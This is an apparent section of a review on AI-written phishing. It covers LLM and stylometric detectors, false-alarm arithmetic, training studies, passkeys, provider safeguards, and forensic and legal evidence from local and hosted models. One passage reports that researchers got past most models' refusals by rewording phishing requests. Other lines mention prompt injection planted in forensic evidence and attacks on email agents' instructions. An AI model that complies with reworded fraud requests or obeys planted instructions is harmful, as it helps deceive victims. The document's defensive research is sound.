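Heiding's team also tested language models as detectors, in the third quarter of 2024. They started with five models and 20 emails, five of them legitimate. The models did better when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what its intention was. When asked about suspicion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly, but Mistral's model also flagged many legitimate emails.

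In a larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 381 emails for suspicion from 0 to 100, based on each email's sender address, subject and text. Emails scoring 50 or more were classed as phishing.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, addressed to invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
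| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97%), while GPT-4o caught about 96 (26%), as calculated from its reported percentages. A different cut-off would not have helped GPT-4o much, because it gave legitimate emails an average score of 22 and the phishing emails that Claude wrote for invented people an average of 24. Claude's average scores were 15 for legitimate emails and about 80 for AI-written phishing emails.

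The test's main weakness is that it included only 18 legitimate emails. Claude flagged none of them, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 19%, which would make a filter unusable. The AI-written emails were also less varied than their number suggests, because the same instructions produced all of them. Claude often mentioned the sender's address when explaining its suspicions, so its success may owe more to the attackers' domains than to the text. Detection based on domains would still be useful to a company, but it would not help against an email from a colleague's hijacked account.

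All ten emails that Claude missed were ordinary phishing emails, some from 2007. Heiding and colleagues note that the models may have seen these emails in training. If memorisation explained Claude's high scores, Claude should have done best on these emails.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* uses 3,300 real phishing, spam and valid emails, plus six variants of each written by a language model (19,800 in total). It is a harder test in one respect, because the valid emails have AI-written versions too, so a detector cannot do well by recognising AI style. Qwen-2.5-72B and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro both detected phishing well without any training examples, but their results depended on whether they received the metadata. They also had trouble telling spam from valid email, a distinction that depends partly on the recipient.

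Chen and colleagues tested five academic and five commercial detectors on phishing that language models had written in different ways. They conclude that defences need testing against several models and methods. GPT-4o's results, for example, ranged from 2% to 50%. The instructions given to a detecting model matter too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents failed more than 97% of the time when researchers had searched for instructions that made them fail.

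### False alarms when phishing is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few of the messages it checks are phishing. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 are phishing. A detector that catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages gives

- 0.90 × 500 = 450 correct alerts, and
- 0.01 × 99,500 = 995 false alerts.

Of the 1,445 alerts, 31% are phishing. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are phishing, *h* the share of phishing caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

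*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |
| 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 11% (GPT-4o's rate in 2024) | 450 | 10,945 | 4% |

Catching all 500 phishing emails at a false alarm rate of 1% would raise the last figure only from 31% to 33%. The false alarm rate matters far more, but studies with a handful of legitimate emails cannot measure it well enough. Researchers need thousands of them to tell a rate of 0.1% from 1%.

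A language model's alerts are less reliable when it runs behind an ordinary filter. If the filter has already removed 400 of the 500 phishing emails, and the model finds 90 of the remaining 100 but still raises 995 false alarms, only 8% of its alerts are correct. The model may still be worth having, because those 90 emails would otherwise have reached people. A company might respond to such alerts by adding a warning to the message instead of blocking it.

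Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs between $3.36 and $8.94, depending on the model. At their lowest conversion rate, they calculate that screening pays for itself if phishing makes up at least 0.69% to 2.56% of email, and they cite an estimate that the real share is about 1%. But their thresholds match a calculation that assumes every phishing email gets a click. With their own click rate of 54%, the thresholds rise to between 1.3% and 4.7%, all above 1%. At their highest conversion rate, the corrected thresholds stay below 0.4%, so the conclusion depends on the conversion rate, which nobody has measured. The calculation also leaves out the cost of false alarms.

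### Detecting AI is not detecting fraud

Some detectors look for signs that a language model wrote an email. Opara and colleagues, cited by Heiding's team, found in 2025 that phishing written by GPT-4o could get past the filters of major email providers. They built a detector based on writing style that reached 96% accuracy. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that Bethany and colleagues trained a detector that scored 98.96% on phishing written by language models.

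Such scores are useful only if AI-written email is mostly malicious, which it isn't. Suppose that in the example above, half of the 500 phishing emails are AI-written, and that staff, customers and suppliers used a chatbot to write 30% of the harmless messages. A detector that recognised AI writing perfectly would flag 250 phishing emails and 29,850 harmless ones, and would miss the other 250 phishing emails, including any as good as the hand-written ones at Braunschweig.

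Chen and colleagues write, "Identifying AI authorship does not imply recognizing deceptive intent". They add that someone who recognises phishing may still click, so even a correct warning does not always prevent harm.

AI authorship is also getting harder to detect. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude was worse at recognising AI-written emails than suspicious ones, and it recognised emails from the older GPT-3.5 more easily than those from newer models. By contrast, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* describes a phishing detector trained only on older phishing and harmless email that still reached an *F*<sub>1</sub> score of 91% on a set that included 333 AI-written spear phishing emails. The detector presumably picked up something that old and new phishing share, such as what the email asks the reader to do.

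### Staff training

Employers train staff to recognise the phishing that filters miss. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found training effective and three that found little effect, and recommend it only as one part of a defence.

The healthcare experiment by Ho and colleagues, one of the three that found little effect, tested two common kinds of training. Employees who had recently taken the yearly security course were not significantly less likely to fail a simulated attack. Embedded training, which shows people a page of advice as soon as they click, lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points on average, and most people spent little time on the page. It is also limited by design, because only people who click see the advice.

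*Why security awareness training doesn't work* (Geller, 2025) generalises from research of this kind to conclude that simulations and webinars are ineffective. Ho and colleagues showed only that the usual forms of training did little at one organisation. A different kind of training might do better.

Companies that sell training report much larger effects. KnowBe4 says that organisations in Africa can reduce their susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of training (Davison, 2026, *Security awareness training can curb phishing*). KnowBe4's report draws on 42 million simulated attacks worldwide, but without an untrained comparison group it cannot show that training caused the drop. Failure rates can also fall because staff learn to recognise the company's templates, because the emails become easier to spot, or because customers who see no improvement cancel before the year is over.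 These explanations do not apply to the experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which trained and untrained employees faced the same campaigns.

Publishing the test emails would help outsiders judge such claims. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a 12-month study with more than 13,000 simulated attacks at 20 organisations, released its templates with notes on the emotional and contextual cues in each. Other researchers can use these to check whether the later emails were easier to recognise.

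### Why clicks are a poor measure of training

Pistachio, another company that sells training, warns against judging a programme by its click rate. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* starts from 2,473,158 simulated attacks on 1,288 organisations, but its findings come from the 648 organisations, with 123,692 users, that have a complete 12-month record. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that the analysis of change over time uses 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the total.

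Click rates rose for the first six months and then fell. Pistachio attributes the rise to harder tests, since about half of the emails at the six-month stage were in its hardest category. A click rate can therefore rise because the tests have improved or fall because staff have memorised a few templates.

Pistachio recommends tracking how many people give up credentials and how many report the email, as well as how many click. From the six-month peak to the twelve-month stage, clicks fell by 27%, credential leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. There were 1.3 reports per click at three months and 1.8 at twelve, which implies about 1.6 at six months given those falls. The ratio therefore improved faster between three and six months, when clicks were rising, than afterwards. A company that tracked only clicks would have seen its results get worse in that earlier period.

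These figures do not show that training caused the improvement, because the study had no untrained group and, as Pogorelec notes, each stage covers a somewhat different set of organisations and users. People also received fewer simulated attacks at the twelve-month stage than at six months, an average of 2.8 instead of 3.5. If Pistachio counted clicks per user and not per email, this 20% drop would explain most of the fall in clicks and all of the fall in reports.

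A security team can use one employee's report of a phishing message to find and delete similar messages in other people's mailboxes. Personalised phishing makes this harder because, if every message is different, the team has to search for the sender, link or server instead of the text. Some employees who have clicked may also be afraid to report it because they expect a disciplinary warning. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, found that 88% of organisations measured click rates in simulated phishing and that 42% had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

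Some people will click on phishing messages whatever training they receive. Among Pistachio's users, 28.5% of IT staff clicked on at least one simulated attack during the year. On the first simulation, 1.57% of all users gave up their credentials. At that rate, about eight people in a company of 500 would do so, and an attacker may need only one of them.

### Sign-in that a fake page cannot capture

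Many organisations protect accounts with a second login check, often a short code sent to a phone. This stops an attacker who has only the password. But if a user types both the password and the code into a fake copy of the sign-in page, the attacker can pass them to the real site before the code expires.

Phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses passkeys or hardware security keys, removes the secret that she could type. It works as follows:

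1. When Lind sets it up, her device creates two linked keys for that website. It keeps the private key, gives the site the public one, and records which domain they belong to.
2. When she signs in, the site sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the device along with the address of the page that is open.
4. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address. If it finds one and she approves with a fingerprint or PIN, it signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
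5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks that the signed address is its own.

On the copied page, the process stops at step 4 because the device has no key for that address. Even if the email convinces Lind, she cannot hand over a key she never sees. Forwarding the real site's challenge does not help the attacker either, because a signature for the wrong address would fail at step 5. None of these steps involves judging the message, so a better-written email does not improve the attacker's chances.

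The protection covers only this kind of theft, and attackers can go around it in several ways:

- If the site still accepts a password and a code as a fallback, the attacker can ask for those.
- Device code phishing, which EvilTokens uses, takes place on Microsoft's real page, so the passkey works as it should and the attacker still gets in.
- Malicious software on the victim's device can steal a session after a proper sign-in.
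- A colleague who believes a request to change a supplier's bank details can make the payment from their own account, with no sign-in for the attacker to fake.

Payment fraud needs its own controls. The insurer Travelers, cited in *PiMRef*, advises that a second person should approve financial transactions. This works best if the second person checks independently, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from the company's own records, because someone who only reads the same forwarded email may believe it too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, language models similarly suggested confirming a suspicious request through another channel.

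Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting the damage by giving each account only the access it needs and separating parts of the network. In the theatre example, Lind's mailbox would then be less useful to a thief, though the thief could still use it to write to her colleagues.

### Refusals, bans and local models

Model providers can try to stop phishing before anyone sends it. Heiding and colleagues got round most models' refusals by rewording their requests, as Hazell had done with GPT-4, and no model refused to research a target. They warn that stricter refusals would also block honest users.

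Saha Roy and colleagues trained a classifier on requests for phishing pages and for ordinary web pages. They had it read each new request together with the earlier ones in the conversation, to infer the user's intention. A request for a login page is harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious if the user also asks for the passwords to be sent elsewhere. The classifier was right 96% of the time. It also recognised 97% of requests generated by a public version of FraudGPT and 91% of those from WormGPT, two chatbots associated with cybercrime.

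Unlike a phishing website, a phishing email contains no function that sends the password to the attacker. The team's classifier for email requests still reached 94% accuracy, but its harmless examples came from the archived mail of the energy company Enron. It may have learned to tell office correspondence from scams, which is easier than telling marketing emails from scams. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless requests. At that rate, if one in 1,000 requests to a provider were for phishing, only about one in 50 flagged requests would be for phishing.

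This is a reason to judge accounts instead of single requests. A series of requests for profiles of 300 named people and then an email to each looks more suspicious than any one of those requests. A provider can ban the account and keep the records for investigators. But the attacker may open another account, and Google's success in spotting state-backed groups depended partly on already knowing about them.

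Refusals and bans do not apply to a model that an attacker runs locally. The attacker can change the model's instructions or retrain it, and no provider has a record of the requests.

Safeguards on hosted models can push attackers towards openly available models that write less convincing emails, but they cannot prevent a phishing campaign. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* scored 17,916 emails from five models on yes-or-no criteria such as persuasiveness and credibility. GPT-4 met the persuasiveness criterion more than 98% of the time, Google's openly available Gemma 96.3% and Meta's LLaMA 78.5%. On credibility, Gemma met it only 59.4% of the time and LLaMA 57.3%. These scores do not measure clicks, and emails from the small local models at Braunschweig still got 10.4% of recipients to click.

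## The evidence left for investigators

An attacker who runs a language model locally leaves no record of requests with a provider, but most of a phishing campaign still relies on other companies' computers. These companies answer the searches, register the domains, carry the messages, host the page and move the money, and they keep records for their own purposes. Digital forensics is the work of finding such records, preserving them and explaining them to a court. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, describe how the FBI identified the people behind a 2020 cryptocurrency scam on hijacked Twitter accounts. Investigators compared chat logs, leaked databases from hacker forums, cryptocurrency transfers and internet addresses. Investigating automated phishing requires the same kind of comparison.

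### Records at each stage

The table traces a campaign like the one against Marta Lind's theatre. The periods are approximate because they depend on each company's settings and on local law.

| Stage | What it leaves | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Search queries and page visits, with times and internet addresses | Search company, websites | Often weeks or months |
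| Writing with a hosted model | Requests, answers, account and payment details | Model provider | Depends on the provider's policy and the customer's contract |
| Writing with a local model | Model files, prompt histories, logs | Attacker's computer | Until someone deletes or overwrites them |
| Registering domains | Customer and payment details, registration date | Domain registrar | Usually longer than the registration itself |
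| Sending | Connection times, sending account | Mailing service or server company | Days to months |
| Delivery | The message and its headers, the filter's verdict | Recipient's mail system | The message until someone deletes it, logs for less time |
| Landing page | The page, visitors' addresses, stolen passwords | Hosting company, attacker | Often until the host removes the page |
| Using the stolen account | Sign-in times and addresses, changes to the mailbox | Account provider, victim's employer | Often 30 days or less |
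| Victim's device | Browser history, downloaded files | Victim or employer | Weeks to years |
| Payment | Account holders, amounts, dates | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Years, and permanently on a blockchain |

Each mail server that handles a message adds a line at the top of its headers, with the time and the address of the computer that sent it the message. An investigator can trust the lines that the recipient's own servers added, but lines further down may come from a server the attacker controls and could be false. The headers therefore reliably identify the last computer outside the recipient's organisation, which may be a rented server far from the attacker.

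Some of the most useful records disappear first. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, reports that sign-in and audit logs for AI agents in Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage accounts, expire after 7 to 30 days unless the company sends them elsewhere. Suppose the theatre's sign-in logs have the same limits. The attacker gets into Lind's mailbox on 1 March, the theatre pays the wrong account on 20 March, and the contractor asks about the missing money on 25 April. By then, 55 days after the break-in, the log of it is gone. The bank still has a record of the transfer, and Lind may still have the email.

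### Linking messages that share no wording

When a model writes each email in a campaign separately, a security team cannot find the others by searching for a sentence from one reported email. But the emails may still share a sender, a domain or a server.

The Braunschweig campaign had thousands of different texts, but Czybik and colleagues reused the same invented senders for many recipients. The senders' domains fell into five categories, such as conference invitations and training, and all of them led to one server. Each link consisted of the sender's domain and a random string of 22 characters. If an employee had reported one of these emails to a security team that knew nothing of the exercise, the team could have worked outwards from it:

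1. Search all mailboxes for the domain in the reported email. This finds the other emails from the same domain, probably hundreds of them.
2. Look up the server behind that domain, and find other domains that lead to the same server.
3. Search the mailboxes for those domains, which finds the rest of the campaign.

The random strings made every link different, so blocking the reported link would have protected nobody else. But the format stayed the same, and a search for it could also find domains the team had missed. The search would return some harmless newsletters too, because legitimate mailing software uses similar strings to count clicks.

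A shared feature is strong evidence of a connection only if unrelated messages rarely share it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = probability of the finding if the claim is true / probability of the finding if it is false

The odds of the claim after the finding are the odds before it multiplied by *LR*. Suppose two emails came through the same large mailing service, which carries 20% of all email. A second, unrelated email would have about a 20% chance of coming through the same service as the first, so *LR* is at most 1/0.2 = 5, even if emails from one campaign always share a service. If both emails instead link to an obscure domain registered a week ago, the chance of a coincidence is tiny and *LR* may be in the thousands.

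Even a very strong connection may lead investigators to a tool rather than a person. In the experiment, the delivery system added the random strings to the links, and the server ran a commercial training platform. Other customers of that platform may well send links in the same format. Customers of a criminal service such as EvilTokens also share software, so two emails that lead to the same service may come from unrelated attackers. To tell them apart, investigators need the service's customer records or a feature specific to one customer, such as the account that receives the money.

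Attackers can break some of these connections by spreading a campaign over more domains and servers. They still have to obtain and pay for each one, and the registrar's records link domains that one customer bought in the same hour with the same card.

### What a local model leaves on a computer

When an attacker uses a local model, the requests and answers can be found only on the attacker's own equipment. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined what investigators would find there after someone used Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp, three popular programs for running local models. Ollama runs models in the background and accepts requests from other programs, while LM Studio has a chat window like a commercial chatbot's. Both use llama.cpp, which people can also run directly by typing commands.

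Murtuza set up clean virtual machines (simulated computers) with Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux and copied the whole disk before and after installing each program. Comparing the copies showed which files the program had created. Murtuza then ran a fixed script of ten prompts, including everyday questions, requests for code and unusual keywords that would be easy to search for. Monitoring software recorded the files each program read or changed, and Murtuza copied the computer's memory during the chats. After a normal shutdown, Murtuza searched the disk for the prompts.

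| Program | Recovered from the disk | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and the model's answers, with times and settings | None in this test |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed as commands | No answers, and no prompts sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | All the prompts or none, depending on how the user ran it | Relies on the operating system's record of typed commands |

The files are in plain text, so an examiner does not need to decode them. The results for Ollama and LM Studio were the same on both operating systems. Logs can also show when a program loaded a model and received requests. Ollama keeps a list of the models the user has downloaded, with a hash for each part. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so examiners can establish exactly which version of a model was present. LM Studio may keep copies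 of documents the user gave to a model, even after the user deletes the originals. In a phishing case, these could include notes on the targets.

Murtuza's ten prompts are enough to show that a program writes prompts to a file, but not whether the file would survive months of use and several updates. The versions tested date from August 2025. The paper lists LM Studio as version 0.3.24 but gives installation files with 0.2.22 in their names. An opposing lawyer would want to know which version Murtuza tested, because the program has changed where it stores some of its data between versions.

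A bigger limitation for phishing cases is that Murtuza tested a person typing prompts, not a program sending them. Czybik and colleagues ran their models through Ollama, using software that had a model read 20,050 web pages, then made three more requests for each of 4,010 people, to write a profile, choose a sender and write an email. If Ollama behaved as it did in Murtuza's test, its prompt history would contain none of these 32,080 requests. LM Studio, however, keeps a separate record of requests from other programs.

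An examiner would probably find better evidence in the campaign software. It has to store the target list and the finished emails somewhere to send them, and it contains the instructions that produced the emails. Ollama's log might also show about 50 hours of almost continuous requests, a very different pattern from the one a person chatting would leave.

Murtuza assumes that investigators have legal authority to copy the whole disk and memory, and that the suspect is not an expert in hiding evidence. The paper excludes full disk encryption as an advanced technique, but many ordinary laptops now encrypt their disks by default, so this also excludes some suspects who took no special precautions. Yin and colleagues write that the FBI needed months to get into the damaged, encrypted iPhones of the man who attacked a naval base in Pensacola in 2019.

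The study also doesn't cover rented servers. An attacker who rents a graphics processor by the hour may have few of these files at home, so the rental company's billing records may be the best evidence available.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program can indicate how skilled and cautious they are, because llama.cpp leaves the least evidence behind. This is a weak indicator, because many programmers use llama.cpp for its speed and its ability to run on modest hardware, and they vastly outnumber criminals who choose it for secrecy.

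### Provider records

The records of a hosted model's provider have three advantages over files on a suspect's computer: the suspect cannot alter them, they cover requests from software as well as typed ones, and they connect requests to an account, a payment and an internet address. If the provider has the exact text of Lind's email, recorded shortly before the email arrived, that is strong evidence that somebody using the account produced it. Google used records of this kind to link a group's questions to Gemini with its later phishing.

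Investigators first need to know which provider to ask, and an email rarely reveals that. They then need legal authority. In the United States, police generally need a warrant for the content of stored communications but can obtain basic customer details with a subpoena. While they apply for a court order, they can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can renew the request once. A request to a provider in another country may have to go through that country's authorities, which can take months.

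A preservation request does not bring back records that the provider has already deleted. If a provider keeps records for 30 days, a preservation request sent on the day the theatre learned of the fraud would come 25 days too late to save the records for the email that deceived Lind. The provider might have kept them longer if its monitoring had flagged the account, but an attacker who asks for ordinary business emails may never be flagged.

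The customer details may also be false. An attacker can pay with a stolen card, and if a criminal service resells access to a commercial model, the provider's records lead to the reseller. A local prompt history is often easier to connect to a suspect, because police find it on a computer in the suspect's possession.

### What the text alone can prove

Sometimes investigators have little more than the email. They might use its text to argue that a model or a particular person wrote it.

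For the first claim, the likelihood ratio is the share of AI-written texts that a detector flags divided by the share of human-written texts that it flags. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By OpenAI's own figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones, a ratio of 2.9. If an email had a 50% probability of being AI-written beforehand, a flag from this detector raised that probability to only 74%.

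Newer detectors have much better reported figures, such as 98.96% for the one Bethany's team trained. But an error rate measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written. For such writers, a flag had a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.61, or about 1.6, even if the detectors caught every AI-written text. Many people write business emails in a second language, and phishing emails are often much shorter than essays, which gives a detector less text to analyse.

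Barracuda's researchers could allow for false alarms because they were estimating the share of AI-written messages among hundreds of thousands of emails. A court judging one email cannot make the same allowance, because it must decide whether that particular email is a false alarm. Even proof that a model wrote the email would not identify the sender, since millions of people use the same models.

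Examiners who recover the prompt, the model and its settings from a suspect's computer can try to regenerate a phishing email. Language models make random choices, but a program can repeat them if it starts from the same number, called a seed. Running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed on similar equipment should then give the same or nearly the same text. If the result matched a whole phishing email, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. Murtuza proposes a weaker check of whether a model on the computer could have produced the text. Most models could produce most short emails, so a positive result is weak evidence.

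In authorship analysis, an examiner tries to identify a person by their writing habits. The examiner compares the disputed text with texts the suspect is known to have written, using features such as punctuation, spelling, sentence length and the frequency of common words. The examiner then estimates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the suspect fits than other possible writers. If a model wrote the email, many of its features come from the model. Another customer who gave the model similar instructions would get a similar text, so the ratio falls towards 1.

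Comparing styles can also mislead, because anyone who uses a chatbot for everyday correspondence will have writings that resemble a phishing email from the same chatbot. Examiners first need to establish which of the suspect's texts a model helped to write. The prompts may be better material than the emails, because people usually write prompts themselves. Messages to accomplices may also be in the suspect's own words. Both tend to be short, which limits what an examiner can conclude.

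Mistakes in English used to give investigators a hint about where an attacker came from. Speakers of languages without articles often leave out "the", and people sometimes translate idioms word for word. These mistakes were always weak evidence, because millions of people make them and anyone can imitate them. Language models remove most of them and also translate. Google reported that an Iranian group used Gemini for this, among other tasks. To work out an attacker's origin, investigators now have to rely more on payments, working hours and the language of any prompts or notes they recover.

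### Intent and identity

In a fraud case, prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive someone, not just that the defendant's computer sent a false message. When phishing is automated, much of the evidence of intent lies outside the individual emails. At Braunschweig, a model chose the sender and the topic for each employee, and people wrote only the general instructions. A criminal with similar software might truthfully tell a court that he had never read the email to Lind.

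Someone who knowingly builds or runs a phishing campaign can intend to deceive thousands of people without choosing the story for each one, so leaving that choice to the AI is not much of a defence. But prosecutors have to prove that intention from other evidence, such as the instructions to the model, the invented senders, the page that stored passwords and the account that received the money.

The same files can have an innocent explanation. If police had seized the computers of Czybik and colleagues during the experiment, they would have found profiles of 4,010 people and thousands of deceptive emails from invented senders. The project was legitimate because the university's administration, security office and staff council had approved it, and because the links led to advice instead of a page that stole passwords. Companies that run phishing exercises have similar files. The files can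 prove that somebody prepared deceptive emails, but investigators often have to establish the purpose from contracts, payments and what happened after people clicked.

A prompt history also identifies the user account, but not who was at the computer. Family members share computers, and malware can let a stranger control one remotely. Investigators can compare prompt times with other records, such as door entry logs or the location of the suspect's phone. If a campaign ran unattended for two days, the important time is when somebody started it.

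The same question arises on the victim's side if an AI agent acts for its owner. Suppose Lind's colleague uses an agent that reads the fraudulent request and changes the contractor's bank details. If the agent works through the colleague's account, the log may look as though the colleague made the change. Microsoft is previewing a system that gives local agents, such as the programming assistant Claude Code, their own identities. According to Robinson, a company's records can then show which agent requested access, as well as which employee runs it. This would help the company tell whether to correct the software or talk to the employee, if someone reads the logs before they expire.

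### Evidence in court

Before relying on a digital file, a court has to know that nobody has altered it. Investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence, when, and what they did with it. They usually also calculate a hash of the disk copy at the start and check it again later, as Murtuza did. A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since the examiner made it, but not whether someone planted a file on the computer before the police arrived.

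It also does not protect the examiner's interpretation. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) warn that people under investigation can write evidence to mislead the AI tools that examiners use.

The search also has to stay within the warrant. Murtuza points out that prompts can reveal more than a diary, since people ask chatbots about their health, money and private worries. An examiner searching for phishing prompts will probably see many that have nothing to do with the case.

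US federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. The *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, has them consider factors such as whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether experts have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. Murtuza argues that the study helps meet this standard because its steps are reproducible and it reports quantitative results.

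The argument works better for some factors than for others. Another examiner can repeat the test, but recovering all ten prompts does not establish an error rate of zero, because Murtuza knew what the prompts were and where the experiment had put them. A proper estimate would need examiners who do not know what happened on each computer, and some computers used only for harmless purposes. Developers of AI-text detectors do publish error rates, but those rates may not apply to a short email from a newer model.

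If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert to show that the method is reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply if an ordinary witness reports what the tool said. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, who gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents this. The same gap would cover an officer's testimony that a chatbot had recognised a suspect's writing style.

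Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, received mixed comments, and most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee prepared a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence, but recommended no action on it yet. Under this draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases the court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

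The rule was not in force as of early December 2026. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body also declined to move it forward in June. The new draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* was written for a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary. Bellin's abstract says that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment, which is true of the published text, but the committee kept the revised draft for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work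 on AI rules.

Murtuza cites the proposed rule as a reason to document how a model produced a text. But neither version would usually cover a phishing email or a prompt history, because prosecutors offer those to show what somebody wrote or sent, not as a machine's conclusion about a disputed fact. The rule would matter for results from an AI-text detector or from a program meant to match an email to its author.

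Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an ordinary computer log is genuine, so nobody has to testify to that. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules stresses that the certificate establishes authenticity, not the reliability of the content. A certified detector report could still be wrong about who wrote an email.

Defendants may also claim that someone used AI to fabricate the evidence against them. Normally, a party only has to offer enough proof for a reasonable jury to find an item genuine. The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), under which a defendant who alleged fabrication by AI would first have to present evidence of it. The prosecution would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The draft covers text as well as images and sound, so it could apply to a prompt history. The committee is holding it in reserve, partly because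 only 15 judges in a survey of the federal courts reported dealing with deepfake issues. Under either standard, a prompt history is easier to defend if it matches records that the police never controlled, such as the email in Lind's mailbox and the registrar's receipt for the domain.
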